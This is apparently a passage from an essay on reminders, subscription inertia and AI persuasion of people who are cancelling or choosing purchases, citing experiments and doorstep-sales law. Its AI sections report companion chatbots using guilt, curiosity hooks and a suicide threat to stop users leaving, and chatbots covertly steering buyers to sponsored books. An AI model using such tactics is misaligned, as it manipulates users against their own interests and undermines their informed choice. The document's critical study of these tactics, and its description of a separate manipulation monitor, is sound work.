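Hunt worked with the J. L. Hudson department store in Detroit, which supplied the names of customers who had just bought a refrigerator. Hunt randomly divided them into three groups. The first received a letter from the manager of the appliance department. The second received a telephone call from Hunt, who posed as an employee with the store's permission. The third received neither. About a week after the purchase, professional interviewers visited the customers and asked how much they doubted their choice of store and brand.

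The letter thanked the customer and told her that other customers' experience with her brand had been "particularly favorable". It added that the store's service records showed the refrigerator to be excellent. A typist filled in whichever brand the customer had bought, so every buyer got the same praise. The call used similar wording.

| Contact after the sale | Customers interviewed | Doubt about the purchase | Rating of the store's congeniality |
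|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 43 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| None | 66 | 2.11 | 1.95 |
| Telephone call | 43 | 2.31 | 2.40 |

Both scales run from 1 to 7, and lower scores are better for the store. The letter seems to have reduced doubt slightly and the call to have increased it. Only the difference in doubt between the letter and the call was statistically significant, so Hunt had no firm evidence that either was better or worse than no contact. Interviewers reached only 45% of the sample. Customers who got the call rated the store worse on all five measures of its image, although the groups differed significantly only on congeniality. Hunt guessed that they had suspected a hidden motive, disliked the interruption or taken the call for a sales pitch.

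The average customer in every group started with little doubt. A store that reassures everyone mostly reaches people who are content, and a call asking them to think about their refrigerator may make some of them doubt their choice. Hunt didn't measure cancellations. One customer had cancelled her order and bought a refrigerator elsewhere, but Hunt dropped her from the analysis because her answers were about the other store.

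Donnelly and Ivancevich studied cancellations in a 1970 experiment with car buyers. Ivanov, Parker and Compton (2011) report in *The Potential of Inoculation in Reducing Post-Purchase Dissonance* that buyers backed out more often when they did not receive reassuring information. So reassurance can apparently prevent cancellations, but their summary doesn't include how many it prevented or whether the buyers who went ahead were pleased with their cars.

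Ivanov and colleagues think sellers can do better than praise, because praise wears off and leaves customers unprepared for new information. They propose inoculation, in which the seller warns customers that their good opinion of the product will be challenged, presents some of the objections and refutes them. Earlier experiments suggest that inoculation also protects people's attitudes against arguments they have not heard before. Ivanov and colleagues argue from theory and report no experiment on buyers.

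The proposal is worrying for buyers. The paper's term for unsettling information that reaches a buyer after a purchase is "cognitive intrusion", and the brother's warning about wiring would count. On Monday evening the salesperson could say, "People will tell you there are extra costs, but they usually haven't read the contract." The buyer might then dismiss her brother's warning without checking it. The legal scholar Sven Hoeppner has argued that doorstep sellers can similarly use buyers' desire to be consistent to keep them from cancelling until the withdrawal period ends.

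### When pressure backfires

The response to Hunt's telephone call resembles reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose. Jack Brehm, who had run the gift experiment, set out the idea in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). People who feel reactance may restore their freedom by doing the opposite of what the other person wants, or just by disliking that person. Fitzsimons and Lehmann showed in *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004) that unsolicited advice can have this effect on consumers. When an expert recommended against an option that people already favoured, some became more determined to choose it.

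If the battery buyer writes that she is cancelling and the assistant replies with a fifth argument, reactance (the urge to resist pressure) may help her cancel anyway. Reactance gives companies a commercial reason for restraint, but it protects people only from pressure they notice.

Sellers can also reduce reactance by reminding people of their freedom. Guéguen and Pascual (2000) had someone ask passers-by in a French shopping centre for bus money. About 10% gave something, compared with 47.5% when the request ended with a reminder that they were free to accept or refuse. The study involved only 80 people and the effect was unusually large, but Carpenter (2013) pooled 42 tests of the phrase and found that it generally works. Telling a buyer "You're free to cancel at any time" may therefore help persuade her not to cancel, even if it is true.

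### When consistency is reasonable

It is often sensible to stick to a decision. People keep promises because others rely on them. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that they also make plans so that they don't have to keep settling the same questions. Even sunk costs can be useful. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick considers someone who buys theatre tickets in advance because he expects to feel lazy on the night and knows that having paid will get him out of the house. A company that reminded him of what he had paid would be helping him. This raises the question of why it would be wrong to remind the battery buyer that she signed.

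A reminder of an earlier commitment may give a person a reason to weigh, or it may only tell her that she made the commitment. Suppose a woman said on Monday that she wanted a battery to keep her mother's oxygen machine running during power cuts. If an AI assistant mentions this on Wednesday, it points to a reason she may still have. She can ask herself whether her mother still needs the machine and whether the battery is the best way to power it. If the assistant says instead, "You seemed so sure on Monday," it gives her nothing to check. A rough test is to take the commitment out of the message and see whether any reason is left.

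The same test separates two ways of mentioning past effort. If she hears "The wall is already clear, so installation won't take another weekend", she learns that going ahead will now take less work than it would have on Monday. That is relevant no matter who cleared the wall. Saying "You'd be throwing away all that work" is a way to make her feel bad about a weekend she can't get back.

A promise is a harder case, because having made it can itself be a reason to keep it. But the law gave the battery buyer until Friday to withdraw, as both she and the seller knew, so the seller had no right to count on the signature she gave on Monday. She also never asked anyone to hold her to her decision. The smoker who paid for a course to help him quit is different, because he may have paid partly so that someone would hold him to his decision on a bad evening, and he could have told the company this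 when he enrolled.

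## What a reminder does, and when it becomes pressure

Unlike the smoker, who wanted someone to hold him to his decision, many people only need to be reminded of a date. They can keep only so much in mind, so they fail to do things they still want to do, such as paying a bill or collecting a prescription. Economists call this limited attention. It differs from having second thoughts because the person hasn't started to reconsider anything, but a company may call its message a reminder in either case.

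### Experiments with reminders

*Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan and colleagues, 2016) studied 13,560 bank clients in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines who had just opened accounts that committed them to saving towards a goal. The banks sent randomly chosen clients reminders by text or letter, usually once a month. The reminders raised the share of clients who met their commitment by about 3 percentage points from a base of 55%, according to *Featured Solution*, a brief from Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that helped to run the trials. The effect on the amount saved was less certain. J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders and Incentives to Save in Bolivia* reports that it was significant only at the 10% level, even with all three countries combined.

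Some Bolivian clients read "Earn your reward!" and others "Don't lose your reward!", and the two messages worked about equally well. In Peru and the Philippines, the banks sent some clients an extra reminder when a deposit was late, but this had no clear additional effect.

Reminders also bring patients back to clinics. *Text messaging to improve retention in hypertension care in Bangladesh* (Jubayer, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) studied patients who were due to collect free blood pressure pills every 30 days. Among regular attenders, 74.8% came to their next appointment without a text, 76.6% with one text and 78.2% with three. Among patients already overdue, a single text raised attendance from 20.7% to 26.5%, or about one extra visit for every 17 texts. These figures leave out patients whose texts failed to arrive. When they are included, one text no longer made a significant difference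 to regular attenders, though it still did to overdue patients.

Werner, Alsuhaibani and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural economic interventions to reduce health care appointment non-attendance*, reviewed 61 studies, 56 of them on reminders, and concluded that reminders work in many settings. But *Two-way text message interventions and healthcare outcomes in Africa* pooled five trials of texts that patients could answer and found no improvement in attendance over standard care.

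A reminder's wording can also affect whether people attend. In *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments*, Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues (2015) compared differently worded texts at a London hospital trust, where every patient in the study got a text. Patients missed 11.1% of appointments after the standard text and 8.4% after one saying that not attending cost the National Health Service (NHS) about £160. In a second trial, patients missed 8.2% after the £160 text, 9.9% after one saying "Not attending wastes NHS money", and 10.7% after one asking them to be fair to others waiting.

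The £160 text does more than remind patients, since it gives them a reason to act. But every text also explained how to cancel, and the trust counted an appointment as missed only if the patient neither came nor cancelled. Patients could therefore respond to the cost by coming or by cancelling. One text, which said that nine in ten people attend, seems mainly to have led more people to cancel (10.5% against 8.8%).

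### Subscribers who forget to leave

People can forget to cancel subscriptions they no longer want, just as they forget appointments they want to keep. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that companies can choose the length of a free trial to exploit customers' inattention. A company that profits from inattention has little reason to send reminders.

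*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card records to estimate how much companies earn from inertia. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details, or the subscription ends. The ten US services in the study lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

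Some of these people may have forgotten they were paying. Others may have known, but put off the bother of cancelling. The records can't separate the two, so the researchers built a model of each. In the inattention model, subscribers at the average service make an active choice in only 18% of ordinary months. If someone stops wanting the service and doesn't change her mind, the chance that she is still paying n months later is:

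(1 − 0.18)ⁿ

After six months that is about 30%. In this model, inertia raises a service's revenue by 14% to 230%, with an average of 87%. At the service with the largest effect, subscribers stay for 14.2 months on average but would leave after 3.9 if they always paid attention. In the other model, where cancelling is a bother, the average increase is 120%. In the published abstract, Einav and colleagues say only that these frictions "roughly double" revenue. All these estimates assume that the same people would have signed up anyway.

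The researchers suspect that inattention matters more than the bother of cancelling, but they call their evidence circumstantial. Inertia was also stronger among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

A card replacement is more forceful than a reminder, because a subscriber who ignores a request for new card details usually stops paying, while one who ignores an email keeps paying. A reminder alone would therefore probably prompt fewer people to leave. Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effectiveness of consumer financial disclosure*, ran trials with 124,000 British savers and told some of them about better accounts. Switching took about 15 minutes and would have earned them about $190 a year on average, but few switched. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose again every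 six months, with the subscription ending if they did nothing, would remove nearly half of the extra revenue from inertia.

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026), a working paper, compares subscriptions that renew automatically with ones that end by default. In 2018 a European newspaper offered cheap or free trials to 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. Readers were randomly offered either a trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled or one that ended unless they renewed. With automatic renewal, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription during the trial period, so many seem to have foreseen that they would forget or delay cancelling. Over the whole study, which continued for 20 months after the trials, 23% fewer ever subscribed. These percentages describe a small group, since fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed.

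For several months after the trials, the newspaper nevertheless had more paying subscribers among the readers offered automatic renewal. More than half of those whose trials rolled over did not visit the site in the next two weeks. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert subscriber who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month, close to the 82% implied by the card records. When a trial was due to end by itself, the newspaper emailed the reader a one-click renewal link, then several follow-ups if the reader did nothing, but far fewer of these readers went on to pay.

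The study suggests that companies could gain customers and revenue by promising timely reminders and easy cancellation, but it didn't test such a promise. The newspaper's total revenue per reader stayed slightly higher with automatic renewal, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16.

### One message, changed step by step

Suppose the battery company writes to the buyer on Thursday morning, the day before her right to withdraw ends. It then makes the following changes, each in addition to the last.

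| Change | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|
| Original message | "You can cancel your battery contract until midnight on Friday." |
| Add two links | "Keep my order" and "Cancel my order", equally large |
| Remove one link | Only "Keep my order" |
| Add a countdown | A clock running down to midnight on Friday |
| Mention her effort | "You spent three hours choosing this battery." |
| Repeat the message | The same text for the fifth time |

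The original message gives her a date she may have lost track of. The date matters mainly if she wants to cancel. If she is happy with her purchase, she can ignore the message.

The two links save her from searching for the form. Although they look equal, she only ever needs the one for cancelling, because the contract stands unless she cancels. The "Keep my order" link could even harm her if clicking it waived the rest of her withdrawal period. Under an opt-in model, in which a sale lapses unless the buyer later confirms it, she would need that link to get her battery.

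The message becomes pressure when the company removes the cancel link. Every word is still true, and she can still send in the form. But she asked on Wednesday how to cancel, and the company has now made it easier to keep the battery than to cancel. She may also assume that the remaining link is a required formality.

By this standard, some of the texts in the experiments weren't pure reminders either. The Bangladeshi clinics asked patients to visit and gave them no way to decline, and the Bolivian bank told some savers not to lose their reward. But these texts encouraged people to do something they had chosen to do and had given no sign of reconsidering. The battery buyer's question suggests she may no longer want the battery. Trials on people who forgot are therefore weak evidence of how a one-sided message affects someone in her position.

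The countdown adds urgency, and in this message it also misleads. The buyer loses her right to cancel at midnight on Friday. Putting the clock next to "Keep my order" makes it look as if she will lose the battery unless she taps in time, when in fact she will have to pay for it if she does nothing. The same clock next to a cancel link would be accurate and might help her.

The line about three hours appeals to sunk cost, but the £160 text didn't, because patients could still save the NHS that money by turning up or cancelling.

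The fifth message would be a problem even if the company had kept the original wording. A second or third may reach someone who missed the first, and in Bangladesh three texts did slightly better than one, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. By the fifth, the buyer has almost certainly seen the date, and she mostly learns that the company will keep writing. If she has already cancelled, she needs one message confirming the cancellation and no more about keeping the battery.

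### When bringing people back helps them

Contacting people who have stopped coming can help them more than it helps the sender. By the end of 2021, 44% of registered patients in the Bangladeshi programme had not visited a clinic for three months or more. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so they may have felt well while their risk of a stroke rose. Early contact probably matters. Among overdue patients who got a text, 38.5% of those whose last visit was within about three months came in, compared with 5.0% of those who had last visited more than six months ago.

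These patients differ from the battery buyer in several ways. Stopping treatment can cause serious, irreversible harm that they may not notice in time. Their silence is also weak evidence that they have decided to stop, and the clinics give the pills away rather than selling them for profit. These are good reasons to contact people who have gone quiet, and to try more than once.

They are not good reasons to keep pressing a patient who has made a decision. Suppose a woman tells the clinic that she is stopping her pills because they make her dizzy. One of the Bangladeshi texts began "You are late for your BP medicines". If the clinic sent her that text, it would be treating her decision as forgetfulness. The clinic should tell her what could happen if she stops and whether another drug might suit her, and then leave the choice to her.

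A reminder also doesn't need to use guilt, even for a good cause. Werner and colleagues' review includes an Israeli trial in which a text designed to induce guilt cut the odds of a missed appointment by 31%. A text about the cost of the appointment cut them by 28%. That difference is too small to show which text worked better, so the clinic could have got much the same result by stating a fact.

A deadline for claiming a benefit is more like the buyer's Friday, because a person who misses it may lose money for good. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that personalised reminders have helped people in the US submit time-sensitive paperwork for financial aid. Here a countdown would be accurate, and a second message could add something useful, such as which document is missing. The sender's incentives may also be the reverse of the battery company's, since an office that saves money when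 people miss the deadline is more likely to send too few reminders than too many. Still, the reminders should stop if someone replies that she doesn't want to claim.

The hardest case is a user who tells a chatbot that they want to die and then types "goodbye". They may be about to attempt suicide and in no state to weigh that decision, and if the system doesn't respond, there may be no later chance to help. It should therefore ask whether they are safe, give them the number of a crisis line and, where it can, bring in a person.

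The user's words about dying justify the reply, so the exception doesn't cover someone who is merely lonely or bored when they say goodnight. It also doesn't justify keeping the user talking to the chatbot. Companies that profit from long conversations have an incentive to apply the exception too broadly, because "I'm worried about you, please stay" can also make users feel guilty about leaving. One useful check is whether the reply directs the user to help outside the app, such as a crisis line or a friend, or invites them to keep chatting.

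## What experiments show about AI persuasion at the point of leaving or buying

Companion apps often urge people to stay when they say goodbye, though few of those people are in danger. De Freitas and colleagues counted how often this happens and ran experiments to test whether it works. The experiments provide the most direct evidence on how AI affects people who are leaving. For people who are choosing what to buy, it comes from an experiment with e-books in early 2026. There is much less evidence on people who have asked to cancel a contract.

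### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues simulated goodbyes in 200 conversations on each of six apps. Two coders sorted the apps' replies and found six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% |
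| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to need an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Implies that the user needs permission to leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The overall figure of 37% covers only these five. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

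The audit can't show what causes the replies. A company may have instructed its chatbot to try to keep users from leaving, or the underlying model may have learned to do this in training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might object to any goodbye.

### A goodbye followed by "one more thing"

In the main experiment, 1,161 people recruited online chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot the researchers built to resemble a companion app. They then read in a pop-up that their required time was over, and picked one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

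| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
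| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the friendly goodbye. The researchers report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, which refers to the number of messages after "one more thing". The increase was 3.37 messages, more than 14 times the control group's average of 0.23. But an average of 0.23 means that at least 77% of the control group sent no messages, and even a small increase is a large multiple of a number so close to zero. In absolute terms, the average participant stayed 82 seconds longer and typed 15 more words.

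The experiment shows that the tactics prolong a chat compared with a polite ending, but it can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of leaving something unfinished. The control message, "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" leaves it open, and participants had to write back to hear the rest. An honest question, such as whether to save the conversation, might have drawn replies too.

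### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The researchers then checked whether each tactic raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more stayed longer. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing". Under all five tactics, angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not spend more time in the chat, which fits the short, irritated replies that reactance would produce. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not account for any of the tactics' effects. This analysis can only suggest causes, because people gave their ratings after they had stayed or left, and the later part of the chat may have affected what they remembered.

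In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without it. People seem to have stayed to find out what Jessie wanted to say, without expecting to enjoy it more.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, 50 for each tactic. Participants repeated their wish to leave in 75.4% of these, replied politely in 42.8%, showed curiosity in 30.5%, and objected in 14.8% (one reply could fit several categories). Everyone who wrote back after "one more thing" showed curiosity. After the other tactics, politeness was more common. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

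Many of the additional messages were therefore repeated goodbyes. A user who types "I really do have to go" is trying to leave, but a company that measures engagement by counting messages would count that message as a success.

In the follow-up, "one more thing" also worked equally well on people who had chatted for five minutes and people who had chatted for 15. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that nobody should feel immune. The result suggests that appealing to curiosity can work without an established relationship, but both chats were very short compared with the months some people spend with an AI companion.

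### What the tactics cost the company

Companies might avoid these tactics if customers punished them for it. In a further study, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. The averages after "You're leaving already?" (48) and "one more thing" (43) did not differ significantly from the neutral one. People's intention to warn others followed the same pattern.

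The tactic that kept people longest did the company no measurable harm. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas explains that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. The ratings don't quite support that, since participants found "one more thing" more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed something but not minded enough to leave. The comparison may also slightly favor the tactics, because the neutral reply in this study was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put some participants off.

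These ratings measured intentions about an imaginary app, and real customers may be more or less forgiving. If they behave as the ratings suggest, competition will discourage clinging and threats but not curiosity hooks. In an April 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity affects people less when they perceive manipulative intent. Recognising the hook may therefore weaken its effect, if people can be helped to recognise it in time.

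### From paid participants to real users

The researchers told participants when to say goodbye and asked them to wait for Jessie's response, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who decide to leave because they are tired of an app or have something else to do. Participants were also paid, and some may have treated Jessie's last message as part of the job. Every group had the same instructions, so this can't explain the differences between groups, but it may have made the hooks more effective than they would be in ordinary use. Guilt, however, might be stronger in people who care about their chatbot.

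Prolonging a chat is also different from reversing a decision. Jessie's users left about a minute later and lost very little. A battery buyer who asks an assistant what its "one more thing" is would also lose very little, unless the assistant used that minute to talk her out of cancelling.

Some real users have met much stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed for greater intimacy. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship, a step closer to cancelling than saying goodnight is. The researchers recruited partly by approaching people who had posted about their experiences, so the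 study shows that such replies happen but not how often.

There is also evidence that companion chatbots are worse at keeping users than these cases suggest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to a companion chatbot and others to word games. In the four weeks after the study ended, only 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. People who seek out a companion chatbot may well become more attached to it than people who are assigned one. Still, a reply that prolongs a conversation doesn't necessarily keep someone using the chatbot over the following month.

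### Steering readers towards a sponsored book

People usually come to a shopping assistant before they have decided anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly picked a fifth of the books that came up and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

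| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

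Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People who used the neutral chatbot did not pick sponsored books significantly more often than people who used the search page, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. People's choices changed because of the company's instruction to the model, which customers don't see. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

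Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, only 22.3% of participants noticed a bias, but those who did were right about the books 80% of the time.

In the transcripts, the models nearly always praised the sponsored books and rarely invented claims outright. Success was most closely linked to attaching warnings and reservations to rival books or describing them flatly and dutifully. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was also linked to success. Because the models chose these techniques themselves during each conversation, the links may not be causal. When the battery buyer mentions a cheaper battery, an assistant could likewise describe it in one dull sentence and add a caution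 about the warranty.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had been steered to by letting participants swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, because most people in every group gave up their book for a dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. With about 400 people in each group, the test could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

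The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In each of the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Learning about the steering gave some people second thoughts, but most of those who had kept their book kept it again.

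People may resist more when buying a 6,000-dollar battery than a low-priced e-book, because they have more to lose. But a real advertiser could match products to customers instead of promoting them at random, which might make steering easier.

A chatbot's tone may matter less than which information it gives people. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes to a chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. They then divided a virtual €10 between that charity and one they had named as their favourite. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities.

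People who met a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and found it less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to give more. The researchers had predicted the opposite. If the tendency is real, a company can't rely on satisfaction ratings to detect when its chatbot is pressing people too hard, because people may dislike a message and still give in to it. But the evidence is weak, and participants may not have recognized some of the chatbots' personalities. In a separate check, only 59% of participants could tell whether the chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive.

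### Why a label did little

Telling people that a chatbot is promoting something, an obvious remedy, did not produce a statistically significant drop in the share choosing a sponsored book in the book experiment. Among people who read a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" next to each promoted book, 55.5% still chose a sponsored one, compared with 61.2% of those who got no disclosure. A real reduction of several points is possible, and this comparison is less secure than the others because the researchers recruited the two groups in separate waves.

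Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it to the chatbot's advice. The detection scores fit this explanation, since they stayed low even though the label showed which books were sponsored. The chatbot also behaved almost the same with the label as without it. It still undersold the other books, so readers who distrusted the sponsored ones found only dull descriptions of the alternatives. Sometimes the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Some readers may also have seen no harm in a sponsored book that sounded good.

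Another kind of disclosure is telling people that they are talking to a machine. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, in which chatbots that customers took for humans sold as well as proficient staff. When the company disclosed the chatbot at the start of the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers may have become less wary since then. Tannenbaum's own sales agent introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant" and still raised revenue. On sites with human staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the agent bought or booked, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. But the trial did not test the agent without this introduction, so it can't measure how many sales the introduction lost.

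This disclosure may have little effect on users of companion chatbots. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology tells Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding socially. Telling users that Jessie is software also doesn't explain why it says one more thing.

### Warnings during the conversation

Unlike a label, a live warning can respond to a particular message. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot's help. The researchers scripted the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies, such as flattering the user, favouring a brand or claiming to remember the smell of Parisian bread. A separate AI model checked every reply. For some participants, when the model found a tactic,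 a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the tactic and asked a question about it.

| Help that participants received | Followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Live warning that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only dismissable warnings made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. In one of the choices, between two real hotels, the chatbot favoured the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

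Oddly, the warnings did not make people any better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and those who had seen a warning did no better than the others. They also reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Perhaps the interruption led them to check the hotel's ratings, which were a click away, or made them doubt everything the chatbot said.

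The second possibility would be a drawback, because the dog also barked at about four of the 18 ordinary replies. If people turned down good advice as well as bad, the table would not show it. Each group had only 30 people, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The study also can't establish that live warnings work better than a briefing, or that having to write an answer makes those warnings less effective.

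Live warnings have one clear advantage over labels because they can point to the sentence that causes the trouble. When the battery company's assistant brings up the buyer's lost evening, a warning could prompt her to consider whether that evening changes what the battery is worth to her. The company has little reason to provide such a warning, which is partly why Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their monitor separate from the chatbot. But a separate monitor has to read the conversation, which may be private. The researchers suggest that future versions could run on the user's device.

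### Attempts to reverse a real cancellation

No published experiment appears to have had an AI system try to change the minds of people who have asked to cancel a real contract or subscription. The closest is a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. It covered 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations. The AI suggested replies to the human agents, who dealt with the customers. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped agents find out why and propose alternatives, and customer sentiment improved noticeably. But sentiment doesn't show how many customers changed their minds, since a customer can be happy with the conversation and still cancel.

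Companies that sell AI agents for customer retention publish figures on reversals, though they have an obvious interest in reporting large numbers. InfiniteWatch (2026) describes the cancellation call as the last chance to "reverse a decision that took weeks to form". It reports that an AI voice agent raised the share of callers who stayed from 61% to 73% at an unnamed telecoms operator, while discount offers fell by 17 percentage points. With 18,500 cancellation calls a month, that could mean as many as 2,200 more reversals. The figures compare the operator before and after the change, so a competitor's price rise might account for some of the difference. Sierra's *AI agents drive customer retention* credits an agent at another unnamed company with "a 5% increase in plan keeps".

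A company that already runs one of these systems could test it properly without much difficulty. It could process a random selection of cancellation requests immediately and send the rest to the AI. Some months later, it would need to count who was still a customer, ask them whether they were glad they had stayed, and record how many had tried to cancel again. A save rate measured at the end of the call includes none of this, so a caller who gives in but rings back a month later to cancel still counts as a success.

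## Cooling-off periods after doorstep sales

Cooling-off periods let buyers cancel doorstep sales because lawmakers decided that a signature at the front door should bind a buyer less firmly than one in a shop. England adopted a cooling-off period in 1964, Michigan followed in 1965, and a national FTC rule took effect in the United States in 1974. Surveys since then have repeatedly found that few buyers use the right to cancel. This could mean that the right doesn't protect them effectively, that they are happy with their purchases, or that sellers behave better because buyers can cancel.

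### Why lawmakers singled out the doorstep

Unlike shoppers in a store, people who answer the door haven't chosen to look at things for sale, and in the 1960s they often didn't learn straight away that the caller was selling anything. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) draws on hearings that the US Congress and the FTC held at the time. Witnesses described salespeople who posed as survey takers, building inspectors or people delivering free gifts. One seller of photographic supplies titled its order form "Public Relations Report".

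The buyer at home also had no other price to compare. A salesperson could tell her that the discount would disappear if he had to come back, so she could not check other prices first without losing it.

The third worry was that the seller wouldn't leave. Householders can't easily end a sales pitch by walking away, as they could in a shop. Some people signed because they felt they should be polite to a guest, and others because signing was the quickest way to get rid of him. One witness refused a magazine seller twice, heard the whole pitch again each time, and then signed. When he tried to cancel, he found that the company's address was false.

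Maryland's attorney general gave Congress a camera company's sales script that uses a tactic close to low-balling. The salesperson first quotes $9.97 a year, then later mentions that other customers disliked dragging out such a small payment and asks whether the buyer could send $9.97 a month for 15 months instead. The total is about $150 either way, but a buyer who had agreed to pay less than a dollar a month would now pay nearly ten.

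Some of this is out of date. The battery buyer could have looked up competitors' prices on her phone while the salesperson stood in the hall. She could also close a chat with the company's AI assistant far more easily than she could get a salesperson to leave, though the assistant can message her again afterwards.

### How the right works

The seller gives the buyer a copy of the contract with a notice of her right to cancel. This starts a cooling-off period, during which she can cancel without giving a reason, usually by sending a form or a letter. If she cancels, the seller must refund her and she must return whatever she has received. In Australia, according to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), she can instead tell the seller where to collect the goods, and they become hers if nobody comes within 30 days.

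| | United States | European Union | Australia |
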